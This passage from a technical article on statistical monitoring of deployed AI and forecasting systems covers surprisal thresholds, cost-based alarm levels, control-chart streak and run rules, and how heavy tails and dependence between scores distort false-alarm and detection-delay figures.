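Here H* is the average surprisal that would remain with perfect predictions, and U is an upper bound on the extra surprisal that comes from imperfect ones. The proof requires surprisal to be non-negative, which is true for categories and counts but not always for continuous scores. The result then follows from Markov's inequality, which implies that a non-negative quantity with an average of 1 can be 10 or higher at most a tenth of the time.

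The limit is useful for the medical assistant. With perfect predictions, H* is 0.17 nats and the limit is 6.7%, against a true flagging rate of 4%. The limit is much too loose for the daily failure counts, which have an average surprisal of 2.2 nats. A threshold of 7.5 nats gives a limit of 29%, while the predicted rate is 0.05%. For a 500-token reply that averages 1 nat per token, any threshold below 500 nats gives an uninformative limit above 100%.

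Corollary 10 therefore helps an operator work out the most reviewing work that flags could create. It gives no lower limit on flags after a change, so it can't show that the monitor would catch drift. It also assumes a stable environment in which the monitor's predictions don't get worse on average, and drift violates that assumption.

The framework has separate results for alarms based on its risk ratings. If the estimated risk follows a particular normal process in steady state, the chance that a healthy system is above its limit at a given moment is at most ½ exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance to the limit in standard deviations. At three standard deviations this bound is 0.56%, about four times the exact value. Successive risk estimates are correlated, so false alarms would come in clusters, and 1 divided by this figure would not be the mean time between clusters. The result on detection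 delay is weaker still, because it assumes that the monitor is given the new behaviour of the risk as soon as it changes, while a real monitor would have to discover it first.

### When zero is the wrong default

Some measures appear to have a natural threshold. Onnes, Dastani and Renooij (2023), in *Bayesian Network Conflict Detection for Normative Monitoring of Black-Box Systems*, adapted one of these to check whether an AI system's output is acceptable in the setting where it operates, which they call normative monitoring. They compare the output with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, which can include facts about the setting that the AI system never receives as input.

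For an input i and an output o, the measure is ln [P(o) / P(o | i)], with both probabilities taken from the network in the current setting. This is the output's surprisal given the input minus its surprisal when the input is unknown. It is positive when the input makes the output less likely, so zero seems an obvious threshold for flagging.

Onnes, Dastani and Renooij, in *Normative Monitoring Using Bayesian Networks*, argue that the sign of the measure is often a poor basis for raising an alarm. Suppose there are six possible diagnoses, and the monitor flags a diagnosis when the measure is positive, which means the input made that diagnosis less likely. If the input lowers a diagnosis's probability from 90% to 80%, the monitor flags it, although it is still by far the most likely. If the input raises another diagnosis from 2% to 5%, the monitor doesn't flag it, although it still has a 95%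 probability of being wrong according to the network.

Their replacement threshold is ln [r × P(o)], where r is the number of possible outputs. They call it dynamic because it depends on the output and the setting. But P(o) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the rule is to flag the output if P(o | i) is below 1/r. This is the same as a fixed surprisal threshold of ln r, or 1.8 nats for six diagnoses. The setting still matters because it changes the prediction. The rule also depends on how finely the outputs are divided, since splitting one diagnosis into two subtypes would lower the probability threshold for all the others.

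Onnes and colleagues tested the alternatives on a network for heart disease in newborns, which specialists at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London helped build. They simulated an AI system that had no data on the baby's age or on oxygen shortage at birth, and tested 40 sets of symptoms in six settings each. The original conflict measure, with a threshold of zero, flagged 28 of the 240 cases. The adapted measure flagged 12 with the same threshold and 5 with the new one, and only one case was flagged all three times.

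For one set of symptoms, the AI system diagnosed Fallot, a heart defect. The original measure flagged this diagnosis in all six settings, and the adapted measure with a threshold of zero flagged it in none. With the new threshold, the monitor flagged it only for babies in the youngest age group who had been short of oxygen. That seems like a distinction a useful monitor should make, but the experiment had no correct answers to compare with, so it can't show which rule is best. Onnes and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the domain and on how serious each type of error is.

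### Setting the level by cost

Choosing α by its false-alarm rate is convenient because the operator can estimate that rate from healthy data alone. But a rate of 0.27% is not inherently better than 1%. W. Edwards Deming, who helped popularise Shewhart's charts, defended three-sigma limits as an economic compromise between investigating noise and missing real faults.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, makes the costs explicit for the decision to retrain a forecasting model. A control chart triggers retraining when the errors are statistically unusual. Katz would retrain when the expected cost of keeping an outdated model exceeds the cost of replacing it. If p is the probability that the world has changed, leaving the model alone costs p × (bias cost) on average, where the bias cost is the loss from poor forecasts until someone acts. If retraining costs about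 the same whether or not anything has changed, it is worthwhile when

p > (churn cost) / (bias cost)

where the churn cost is the price of retraining unnecessarily, including the risk that the new model is worse. In Katz's example, the churn cost is about $1,000, which covers four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and an allowance for deployment risk. Poor forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. That figure assumes the change is certain. If p were only one third, the model would have to stay outdated for more than six days.

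The same calculation works for an alarm that starts an investigation. If the investigation costs $1,000 and an unnoticed fault would run for ten days at $500 a day, the operator should investigate when p exceeds 20%. To find p from one day's failure count, the operator also needs to know how likely that count would be after a fault. If faults raise the failure rate to 6%, a count of 11 is 25 times as likely after a fault as under the baseline prediction, and a count of 14 is 289 times as likely. With a 1% chance of a fault starting each day, 11 failures give a p of just over 20%. With a 0.1% chance, it takes 14 failures to pass 20%, which happens to be the cut-off under the false-alarm rule.

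This suggests using a lower cut-off when changes are more likely, such as the week after a provider's update. Katz recommends the same for forecasts, with a higher prior probability of change around product launches and new prices. A fixed α does not adjust for these periods.

However, the cost rule requires more guesses. If the fault raises the failure rate only to 3%, a count of 14 is just 6 times as likely as under the baseline, and p is much lower. Katz suggests doubling and halving the cost estimates to see if the decision changes, and accepts that some organisations can't agree on what a bad forecast costs. For most operators, the false-alarm rate is probably the better starting point, because engineers can check it against past data. Operators can then use the costs to judge whether the resulting delay is tolerable.

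### When one observation should be enough

For some acts, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Suppose a coding agent with access to live systems never deleted a production database in 10,000 baseline runs. If every deletion rate was equally plausible beforehand, the predicted chance of a deletion in the next run is 1 in 10,002, a surprisal of 9.2 nats. If an investigation costs $1,000 and further deletions would cost $1 million, the operator should investigate when the probability of a fault exceeds 0.1%. A single deletion will normally raise the probability above that level.

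The pass/fail problem disappears here, because the operator wants an alarm on every failure. But these alarms may still be frequent, even after a clean baseline. If the operator has seen no deletions in 10,000 runs, they can't rule out a true rate of 3 in 10,000 at the 95% confidence level. At 1,000 runs a day, that rate would cause an alarm every three or four days even without drift, and each one would still need a response.

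Surprisal alone can't identify severe acts. An agent that writes a comment in Latin for the first time in 10,000 runs is exactly as surprising as one that deletes a database for the first time in as many runs. Someone has to list the severe acts in advance, and the monitor has to check each run for them separately, because a deleted database might only raise a daily count of failures from 4 to 5.

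## Raising an alarm on a streak

The streak test can catch a week of slightly odd days, which the single-observation test misses. It counts consecutive odd observations and resets to zero at the first ordinary one. The monitor raises an alarm when the count reaches a set number r.

### Two definitions of a streak

One kind of streak test flags every observation whose tail probability is below a level p, such as 5%, and raises an alarm after r flags in a row. A single-observation test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm every 20 observations on average, which is too often to be useful. But if the predictions are right and the observations are independent, the chance that three given observations are all flagged is only 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

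The operator must decide whether flags in opposite directions can form one streak. A refusal count that is unusually high, then unusually low, then high again suggests that the model has become erratic rather than that its refusal rate has shifted. Requiring all three flags to point the same way cuts false alarms to about a quarter, because the second and third flags each have an even chance of matching the first.

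The other kind of streak is r observations in a row on the same side of the predicted median, none of which has to be unusual. If the predictions are correct, the sides are like tosses of a fair coin, so a long streak suggests that the predictions are wrong. This test ignores how far each observation is from the median.

### How long chance takes to produce a streak

Let p be the chance that an observation extends the streak, and Eᵣ the average number of observations until there are r in a row. To reach r, the count must first reach r − 1, which takes Eᵣ₋₁ observations on average. The monitor then needs one more. With probability p, that observation completes the streak. With probability 1 − p, the count returns to zero and the whole wait starts again. So

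Eᵣ = Eᵣ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − p)Eᵣ

Moving the last term to the left gives pEᵣ = Eᵣ₋₁ + 1, and dividing by p gives Eᵣ = (Eᵣ₋₁ + 1)/p. Since E₀ is zero, E₁ is 1/p, E₂ is 1/p + 1/p², and in general

Eᵣ = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ = (1 − pʳ) / (pʳ(1 − p))

The same formula appears in *Tools for the analysis of quantum protocols requiring state generation* (2023), which deals with physical processes that must succeed several times in quick succession.

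The formula can also be derived by counting only the ordinary observations. Each time the streak count is at zero, the next r observations complete a streak with probability pʳ, and otherwise an ordinary one interrupts them. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) proves that the number of interruptions before the first streak therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean (1 − pʳ)/pʳ. Interruptions make up a share 1 − p of all observations, so dividing this mean by 1 − p gives the formula. The geometric distribution also means that false alarms from a streak test are about as irregular as those from a single-observation test.

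For eight observations in a row above the median, p is one half and the average wait is 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 256 = 510 observations. Any given eight observations all fall above the median with a probability of 1 in 256, but the average wait is nearly twice 256 because streaks overlap. After eight in a row, the next observation has an even chance of completing another set of eight. Sets of eight therefore come in clusters of two on average, and the clusters start an average of 512 observations apart. If the monitor accepts a streak on either side of the median, the average wait is half as long, at 255 observations.

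Counts need care because they can equal the median. In the earlier example of 200 replies a day with a 2% failure rate, the median is 4 failures, and about 20% of days have exactly 4. If the operator counts those days as above the median, eight "high" days in a row occur by chance every 210 days on average. If the operator counts them as below, the average wait is 4,414 days. Splitting ties at random brings the wait closer to 510 days, but high and low days are equally likely only if the operator also chooses the right fraction of ties to count as high.

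### Rules from factories and laboratories

In 1956 Western Electric, an American maker of telephone equipment, published a handbook of rules so that its workers would all read control charts the same way. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists four of them. An engineer investigates when one point is more than three standard deviations from the mean, or when enough recent points fall on the same side of the mean: two of the last three more than two standard deviations away, four of the last five more than one away, or eight in a row at any distance.

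Lloyd Nelson's 1984 list of eight tests lengthened the required run on one side from eight points to nine. *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes*, a page by the software company SAS, explains that nine points make a false signal about as likely as under the three-sigma rule. Medical laboratories use a related set, the Westgard rules, to check their instruments on samples with known values. A single result more than two standard deviations out is only a warning, which corresponds to a flag, but two in a row on the same side are grounds for rejecting the analytical run.

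The waiting-time formula gives each streak rule's false-alarm rate if the scores are independent and normally distributed. The waits below allow for streaks on either side.

| Rule | Set | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One beyond 3 standard deviations | All three | 370 |
| 8 in a row on one side | Western Electric | 255 |
| 9 in a row on one side | Nelson | 511 |
| 10 in a row on one side | Westgard | 1,023 |
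| 4 in a row beyond 1 standard deviation | Westgard | 937 |
| 2 in a row beyond 2 standard deviations | Westgard | 988 |

An engineer who applies several rules at once gets the false alarms from all of them, though some overlap. Champ and Woodall (1987), in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, showed how to calculate the combined rate with a Markov chain that has one state for each relevant pattern of recent points. The derivation of Eᵣ above is a small example, with the current count as the state. NIST cites their result that adding the three extra Western Electric rules cuts the mean time to false alarm from 371 observations to 91.75. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, quote a figure of about 95 from tables that Palm published in 1990, a difference too small to matter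 to an operator. For all eight Nelson tests together, simulations in SigmaXL's *Shewhart ARL*, a guide to a commercial spreadsheet tool, give a mean of about 88.5 observations.

These extra rules find small changes much sooner. When the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the three-sigma rule takes 44 observations on average to detect it and the full Western Electric set takes 9. But a good part of this gain comes from accepting four times as many false alarms. A single limit of about 2.56 standard deviations would give the same false alarm rate as the full set and detect the shift in 17 observations on average, so at equal false alarm rates the extra rules reduce the delay from 17 observations to 9.

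Nelson advised users to treat the tests "as simply practical rules for action" (quoted by SAS) rather than take the stated rates literally, because real processes may not be normal or independent.

### Delays at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the operator is worried only about increases. A streak test flags the top 5% of scores, those more than 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, and raises an alarm after three flags in a row. Its mean time to false alarm is 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 observations. A single-observation test has the same mean time if its limit is about 3.68 standard deviations above the mean, where the tail probability is 1 in 8,420.

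After the mean rises by one standard deviation, a flag has a probability of 26%. The formula then gives a delay of 3.9 + 14.8 + 57.2, or about 76 observations. The chance of passing the higher limit rises from 0.012% to 0.37%, so the single-observation test takes 268. The same calculation for other shifts gives these average delays:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | One score above 3.68 | Three in a row above 1.64 |
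|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 8,420 | 8,420 |
| 0.5 | 1,336 | 569 |
| 1 | 268 | 76 |
| 2 | 21 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The streak test detects shifts of up to about 3.1 standard deviations faster than the single-observation test. It is slower for larger shifts because it cannot raise an alarm before the third observation. A delay of one or two observations hardly matters when thousands of chat replies arrive every day, but with weekly evaluations the operator finds out one or two weeks later.

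The shift size at which the single limit overtakes the streak test depends on how rare the operator wants false alarms to be. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis set their tests to one false alarm per 370 observations, with shifts possible in either direction. At that rate, the three-in-a-row test beat the single limit for shifts of 2.2 standard deviations but not 2.4. If the operator wants fewer false alarms, the single limit has to be set further out, and the streak test's advantage extends to larger shifts.

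Another way to detect small changes is to raise an alarm after eight consecutive observations above the median. This test and a single-observation limit of 2.88 standard deviations both have a mean time to false alarm of 510 observations. The median streak takes an average of 59 observations to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 117 for the single limit. For a shift of one standard deviation, the streak takes 19 observations and the single limit takes 34. The single limit is faster for a shift of two standard deviations, taking 5.3 observations compared with 8.9 for the streak.

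All these delays assume that the count is zero when the change happens, but the monitor may already be partway through a streak by chance. Champ (1992), in *Steady-State Run Length Analysis of a Shewhart Quality Control Chart*, calculated average waits for a monitor that has been running for some time. With flags at the 5% level, allowing for a streak already under way barely changes the delay, because the count is usually zero. For eight in a row above the median, it shortens the delay after a shift of one standard deviation from 18.8 observations to about 17.4.

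Streaks help less in the earlier example of daily failure counts. An alarm at 10 or more failures in a day gives a false alarm every 134 days and detects a rise from 2% to 3% in 12 days. An alarm after three days in a row with at least 6 failures gives a false alarm every 130 days and detects the same rise in 11 days. But it takes 3.1 days to detect a rise to 6%, while the single-day alarm takes 1.3. Streaks help more when the operator wants fewer false alarms. An alarm at 12 or more failures in a day gives a false alarm every 1,272 days and takes 54 days to detect the rise to 3%. An alarm after five days in a row with at least 6 failures gives a false alarm every 2,879 days and takes 40 days to detect that rise.

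### One ordinary reply resets the count

The streak test's advantage depends on the fault affecting every observation. A fault in one server or one kind of request may affect only some replies, and each healthy reply in between has a 95% chance of resetting the count.

Suppose a fault hits one reply in ten at random and raises its score by four standard deviations. Nearly all faulty replies get a flag, but the overall share of flagged replies rises only from 5% to 14.4%. A streak of three flags then takes 390 replies on average to appear. The single-observation test takes 16, because one faulty reply above its limit is enough to raise the alarm, however many healthy replies surround it.

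The single-observation test also needs fewer replies to detect the fault when the faulty replies are less extreme. If their scores rise by two standard deviations, it takes 208 replies and the streak test takes 868. If they rise by one, it takes 2,083 and the streak test takes 3,012. The streak test was far better at detecting these same small shifts when the fault affected every reply.

The contrast would be greater still if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as was initially the case in Anthropic's routing bug. If each misrouted reply scored four standard deviations too high, the average wait for a streak would fall only from 8,420 replies to about 5,570, while the single-observation test would take an average of 195.

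An operator can reduce the problem by keeping a separate count for each conversation, since that bug tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. If the fault hits a tenth of conversations, each five replies long, almost every affected conversation produces a streak, and the first alarm comes after roughly 50 replies instead of 390. False alarms don't become more frequent, because the count starts from zero in each new conversation. This only works if a fault that affects one reply also tends to affect later replies in the same conversation.

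Grouping replies into batches also helps, since a fault in a tenth of replies changes every large batch a little. Daily counts can then form a streak even though the faulty replies are scattered, but each step of the streak takes a day.

Resets also weaken streak tests on pass/fail scores. With a failure rate of 2%, two failures in a row occur by chance every 2,550 replies on average. This improves on the single-observation test, which had to alarm on every failure or none. If the failure rate triples, the average wait falls to 294 replies. Requiring three failures in a row reduces false alarms to one every 127,550 replies, or 638 days at 200 replies a day, but detecting the tripling then takes about 25 days. The daily count with a cut-off of 14 took three days and gave far fewer false alarms. The streak test is slower because 94% of replies still pass after the rate triples, and each pass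 discards the evidence from the failures before it.

### Allowing ordinary observations in between

A looser rule raises an alarm when r of the last m observations are flagged, even if the flagged ones are not consecutive. The streak test is the special case in which m equals r.

The wait has a simple formula when r is 2. The first flag takes 1/p observations on average. After that, each gap to the next flag also averages 1/p, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first gap of at most m − 1 observations. The chance that a gap is this short is a = 1 − (1 − p)^(m − 1), so the monitor goes through 1/a gaps on average. The total is

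(1/p) × (1 + 1/a)

With m = 2, a equals p and the formula gives 1/p + 1/p², as it should.

If the alarm requires two flags in the last ten observations, a flagging limit of about 2.68 standard deviations gives the same mean time to false alarm as before, 8,420 observations. When a shift of one standard deviation affects every reply, the average delay is 82 observations, slightly longer than the 76 for three flags in a row. The table shows the delays when the fault affects only a tenth of replies.

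| Shift in the faulty tenth (standard deviations) | One above 3.68 | Three in a row above 1.64 | Two of the last ten above 2.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,083 | 3,012 | 1,904 |
| 2 | 208 | 868 | 191 |
| 3 | 40 | 457 | 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 390 | 29 |

The two-of-the-last-ten rule always performs best or close to best here, and it is far better than the streak test for a partial fault. It is probably the best choice of the three if an operator doesn't know how much traffic the next fault will affect.

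Antzoulakos and Rakitzis studied a variant in which any points between those that count must lie between the centre line and the limit, so a point on the opposite side of the centre line interrupts the pattern. At an average of one false alarm per 370 observations, their three-in-five rule takes 15.5 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 21.5 for three in a row and 43.9 for a single limit. The delays for the three-in-five rule still vary widely. Half are 11 observations or fewer, but one in twenty is about 41 or more. When they allowed as many false alarms as the Western Electric set produces, this one rule detected the same shift in 9.3 observations on average, against 9.2 for the set's four rules together. That favours using one well-chosen rule over a collection.

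The same idea applies to the median. SAS's *Modifying Standard Tests for Special Causes* offers alternatives to seven, eight or nine points in a row on one side, such as 10 of 11, 12 of 14 or 16 of 20. By chance, 16 or more of 20 given points fall on a specified side 0.59% of the time, a rate between those for seven and eight in a row. The 16-of-20 test can raise an alarm even when four of the points fall on the other side.

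Allowing gaps increases false alarms if the flagging level stays the same, because there are more ways to satisfy the rule. The operator has to make flags rarer to compensate. *Tools for the analysis of quantum protocols requiring state generation* shows that, when flags are rare, the wait for r flags within any fixed window is proportional to 1/pʳ, where p is the probability of a flag. Halving p therefore makes false alarms from three flags about eight times rarer, whether the rule requires three in a row or three of the last five.

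Even the more lenient run rules record only whether each observation was flagged. A cumulative sum also uses the size of each deviation, and *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found no convincing reason to add run rules to a cumulative sum.

### A streak is not a trend

Eight daily failure counts above the median form a streak even if they are falling, because a streak depends on the level of the counts and not their direction. Six counts that each exceed the one before form a trend, even if most are below the median. Nelson's list has a separate test for trends, which signals after six points in a row that steadily rise or fall. SAS reports that Nelson meant this test for gradual changes such as tool wear, and the nine-point streak test for a shift in the mean.

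The trend test performs badly even on a model that slowly gets worse, which is the case it seems suited to. Six independent scores have a 1 in 720 chance of being in rising order, since all 720 possible orders are equally likely. Excluding runs that only extend an earlier one, rises alone cause a false alarm about every 840 observations.

If the mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation with every observation, the average wait for six rising scores is still about 400 observations, by which time the mean would have risen by 40 standard deviations. An upper limit of three standard deviations has a similar false-alarm rate, one in 741, and detects the change in about 18 observations. A rule requiring three scores in a row above 1.2 standard deviations has the same rate as the upper limit and takes about 16 observations.

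The trend test fails because it compares neighbouring scores. The difference between two neighbours has a standard deviation of 1.4, which hides a rise of 0.1. A level test compares each score with the baseline, so the small rises add up. The trend test is even worse at detecting a sudden shift, because the scores rise only once and then vary around their new level.

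## Which assumptions each test needs: tails and independence

The comparison of the two tests at one false alarm per 8,420 observations assumed that healthy scores are independent and normally distributed, but scores from a deployed model may be neither. Non-normal tails can make false alarms more than twenty times as frequent in the single-observation test, and dependence between scores can do the same in the streak test.

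### The premises

The single-observation test rests on one premise:

- A share α of healthy observations have a predicted tail probability below α.

If each healthy observation has probability α of raising an alarm, a long record of N healthy observations contains about αN alarms, so the average gap between alarms is 1/α. The observations don't need to be independent. Dependence can bunch the alarms together, but it doesn't change how many there are in the long run.

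The streak test needs two premises:

- A share p of healthy observations get a flag.
- The chance of a flag is still p after any sequence of earlier flags.

A streak test assumes that each observation is flagged with probability p and that the flags are independent. Any three given observations are then all flagged with probability p³. If the streak consists of observations above the predicted median, p is one half, and the first assumption requires only that the predicted median be correct.

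The assumption about p is much easier to check than the one about α. An operator needs about 475 independent healthy observations to estimate a flag rate of 5% with a standard error of one fifth of its value, but about 210,000 to estimate a rate of 1 in 8,420 with the same relative precision.

Small errors in p still matter, because the chance of three flags in a row is p cubed. If 6% of healthy observations get a flag instead of 5%, the mean time to false alarm falls from 8,420 to 4,924. If 55% of observations fall above the supposed median, a run of eight above it takes 263 observations on average instead of 510. *Distribution-Free Control Charts Based on Runs and Patterns* (2018) describes run-based charts whose false-alarm rate is the same for any underlying distribution, so they need no model of the tail, though they still need independent observations.

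### Heavier tails

Drawing independent scores from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom tests the tail premise alone. This distribution is symmetric and bell-shaped, but it produces extreme values more often than the normal. Its variance is 5/3, so dividing each score by √(5/3), or 1.291, gives a standard deviation of 1. An operator who checked only the mean and standard deviation would not detect the heavier tails.

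The single-observation limit is 3.675 standard deviations, which is 3.675 × 1.291 = 4.74 on the original t scale. A t-distributed score exceeds 4.74 with probability 0.256%, so the mean time to false alarm is 1/0.00256, or about 390 observations instead of 8,420.

The streak test's limit of 1.645 becomes 2.12 on the t scale, and the probability of exceeding it is 4.36%. Three flags in a row then take

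1/0.0436 + 1/0.0436² + 1/0.0436³ ≈ 23 + 527 + 12,100 = 12,650 observations

on average. False alarms become rarer because the t distribution, at equal variance, has fewer scores than the normal beyond limits closer than about 1.9 standard deviations. It has more beyond limits further out.

The operator could restore the single-observation test by raising its limit to 7.2 standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation would then take about 4,200 observations to detect, compared with 268 for normally distributed scores. The unadjusted streak test would detect it in about 117 observations.

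Ordinary calibration checks can miss this problem. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024) propose two checks of forecasts above a high threshold. The first divides how often outcomes exceed the threshold by how often the forecasts predicted they would. For the t-distributed scores, this ratio is 0.87 at the streak test's limit and about 22 at the single-observation limit. The second checks whether outcomes that exceed the threshold are as large as predicted.

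Both checks are necessary when predictions vary from one observation to the next. In an example from Allen and colleagues, outcomes follow exponential distributions whose rate varies, and the forecaster draws its predicted rate independently from the same distribution as the true rate. The predicted chance of exceeding any threshold is then correct on average. But if the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, a single-observation test set at 1 in 8,420 would raise an alarm on about 9% of healthy outcomes. Large outcomes come mostly from cases with a low true rate, which the forecaster can't identify. A monitor that can't distinguish hard prompts from easy ones could have the same problem.

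Allen and colleagues also extend a proof that the usual accuracy scores for probabilistic forecasts, called proper scoring rules, can't distinguish a correct forecast from one with the wrong kind of tail. A good average score is therefore no evidence that an alarm level far out in the tail is right. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) suggests measuring the tail error and adding it to the score that training minimises, though this still requires enough extreme observations to measure the error.

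The operator could avoid a tail model by ranking each new surprisal among the baseline surprisals. With n baseline observations, this method cannot give a tail probability below 1/(n + 1). A level of 1 in 8,420 therefore needs at least 8,419 baseline observations, and with exactly that many, only a surprisal higher than all of them would raise an alarm.

### Flags that follow flags

Suppose instead that the tails are correct but the observations are not independent. The test flags 5% of observations overall, but 30% of those that immediately follow a flag. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of just under 0.6 between neighbours would produce this.

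Let b be the chance of a flag after an unflagged observation. For the overall rate to be 5%, b has to satisfy

0.05 = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95b

so b is 3.68%. Write E₀ for the average wait after an unflagged observation, E₁ for the wait after one flag and E₂ for the wait after two. Assuming that only the latest observation affects the next flag,

E₀ = 1 + bE₁ + (1 − b)E₀

E₁ = 1 + 0.3E₂ + 0.7E₀

E₂ = 1 + 0.7E₀

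The last two equations give E₁ = 1.3 + 0.91E₀, and the first gives E₀ = 1/b + E₁. Substituting gives E₀ = 27.14 + 1.3 + 0.91E₀, so 0.09E₀ = 28.44 and E₀ = 316. The streak test gives a false alarm every 316 observations instead of every 8,420, even though its flag rate is exactly right.

Much weaker dependence also does damage:

| Flag rate after a flag | Mean time to false alarm, three in a row |
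|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 8,420 |
| 10% | 2,221 |
| 20% | 624 |
| 30% | 316 |

A test for streaks above the median has the same weakness. If each observation has a 60% chance of falling on the same side of the median as the previous one, a streak of eight above it appears after about 176 observations on average, compared with 510 if observations are independent. A correlation of 0.31 between consecutive normally distributed scores gives that 60% chance.

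The single-observation test still raises one alarm per 8,420 observations. If 30% of its alarms were followed immediately by another, the average cluster would contain 1/0.7, or about 1.4, alarms, and the clusters would be about 12,000 observations apart. An operator who investigates each cluster once would have less work than if the observations were independent.

*Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) gives the general result, which Leadbetter proved in 1983, that the mean cluster size approaches 1/θ as the threshold rises, where θ is a number called the extremal index. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) notes that θ is 1 for normal sequences whose correlations fade quickly enough, so their clustering disappears at very high thresholds. If observations are correlated enough that 30% of flags at the 5% level are followed immediately by another, only about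 5% of alarms at the 3.68 limit would be. The same dependence can therefore harm the streak test but barely affect the single-observation test.

### Where dependence comes from

Replies in one conversation share a user, a topic and a history. They may also share a server, as when Anthropic's routing bug kept sending follow-ups to the wrong server. Counting streaks separately for each conversation was useful in that case, but healthy conversations can produce streaks too, such as when a user brings an unusually hard task. In conversations of five replies, three flags in a row occur by chance in one conversation in 2,759 if flags are independent. If a reply has a 30% chance of being flagged when the previous one was, they occur in one in 93.

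Retries can also make failures dependent. If an agent fails a task because a web page is broken and retries twice on the same page, one external fault produces three failures in a row, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

Dependence within a batch can also make the single-observation test unreliable, because the batch's predicted tail is then wrong. In the example of 200 replies a day with a 2% failure rate, 14 or more failures occur on 0.006% of days if replies fail independently. As an extreme case, suppose the replies come from 40 conversations of five, and each conversation fails completely or not at all. Three or more conversations then fail on 4.6% of days, giving at least 15 failures. The average failure rate is still 2%, but the operator gets a false alarm about every 22 days.

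Time of day may also matter. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They found no overall trend in its 6,930 answers, but attributed about 20% of the variance in the three-hourly averages to daily and weekly rhythms. Together, these rhythms moved the average score by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect that providers serve requests differently under heavy load, but didn't test this. Anthropic denies that it ever reduces Claude's quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

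The reported rhythms would give neighbouring averages a correlation of only about 0.09, because the faster rhythms partly cancel the slower ones. If scores are normally distributed, this raises the chance that one flag follows another from 5% to about 7%, which would roughly halve the streak test's mean time to false alarm. The data come from one model answering one question, so the effect elsewhere could be larger or absent.

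Overlapping windows create dependence even when the underlying replies are independent. If a monitor calculates the failure rate over the past 24 hours and updates it hourly, each value shares 23 of its 24 hours with the previous one. If traffic is even, the correlation between neighbouring values is 23/24, or about 0.96. One hour with a very high failure rate can then cause 24 flags in a row, which the streak test would count as 24 separate pieces of evidence.

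### Checking a record for dependence

A simple check for independence is to compare the flag rate just after a flag with the overall flag rate in a healthy record. In short records, this comparison is biased downwards, so flags that cluster can appear independent, or even appear to make another flag less likely. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved this in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, while re-examining a study of whether basketball players have hot streaks.

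Three tosses of a fair coin are enough to show the bias. For each possible sequence, we record the tosses that follow a head and calculate the share of them that are heads. Six of the eight sequences include such a toss. Their shares are 0 for THT, HTT and HTH, 1/2 for HHT, and 1 for THH and HHH. The average is 5/12 rather than 1/2 because each sequence counts equally, even though sequences with many heads provide more recorded tosses.

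For a record of n independent observations with n₁ flags, the expected flag rate after a flag is (n₁ − 1)/(n − 1), because a flag can't follow itself, which leaves n₁ − 1 flags among the other n − 1 observations. With 5 flags in 100 observations, the expected rate is 4/99, or 4.0%, instead of 5%. If the true flag rate is 5% but the number of flags varies between records, the rate after a flag averages 4.1% for records of 100 observations and 3.0% for records of 20.

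The bias is larger for longer streaks. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that the average share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. An operator who measures how often a third flag follows two would be misled more than one who measures how often a second follows one. If the record consists of many short conversations, the operator should divide the total number of follow-up flags by the total number of chances for one, rather than average the rates from each conversation. In the coin example, the six sequences contain eight recorded tosses, of which four are heads, so this method gives the correct 50%.

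A permutation test avoids the bias. The operator shuffles the record thousands of times and counts how often the flag rate after a flag is at least as high as in the real record. Each shuffled record has the same number of flags as the real one, so the bias affects both equally. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) showed in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* that, for tests of this kind, only permutation tests have an exact false-positive rate.

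Miller and Sanjurjo had concluded that the basketball data contained significant evidence of streaks. After allowing for the number of tests, Ritzwoller and Romano found consistent evidence for only one of the 26 players, and they argued that the experiments were too small to detect realistic streakiness. A monitor with a short record has the same difficulty. In 1,000 observations with 50 flags, about 2.5 flags should follow another flag by chance. If the true rate after a flag were 10%, the expected number would be 5, which is hard to distinguish from 2.5, even though false alarms would be almost four times as frequent. With 10,000 observations, the expected numbers would be 25 and 50, which are easy to distinguish.

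### A monitor that fired on every clean run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, measured how a monitor with a mathematical guarantee behaves when it receives dependent scores. They used three frozen forecasting models and five real datasets covering weather, traffic, electricity use and electrical transformers. A small learning component called an adapter corrected each model's forecasts as the true values arrived. The monitor scored the errors in the corrected forecasts and could change how the adapter learned.

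The monitor used a test martingale, a running measure of evidence that has at most a 5% chance of ever passing 20 if the scores are exchangeable. Scores are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, a weaker condition than independence. The deployed version differed slightly from the textbook one, for example by restarting after each alarm.

The guarantee would allow about 7 of the 135 runs to have any alarms. All 135 had at least one, and some had more than a thousand, although Han and Qu had not corrupted the data. These alarms may not all have been false, because real weather and traffic do change.

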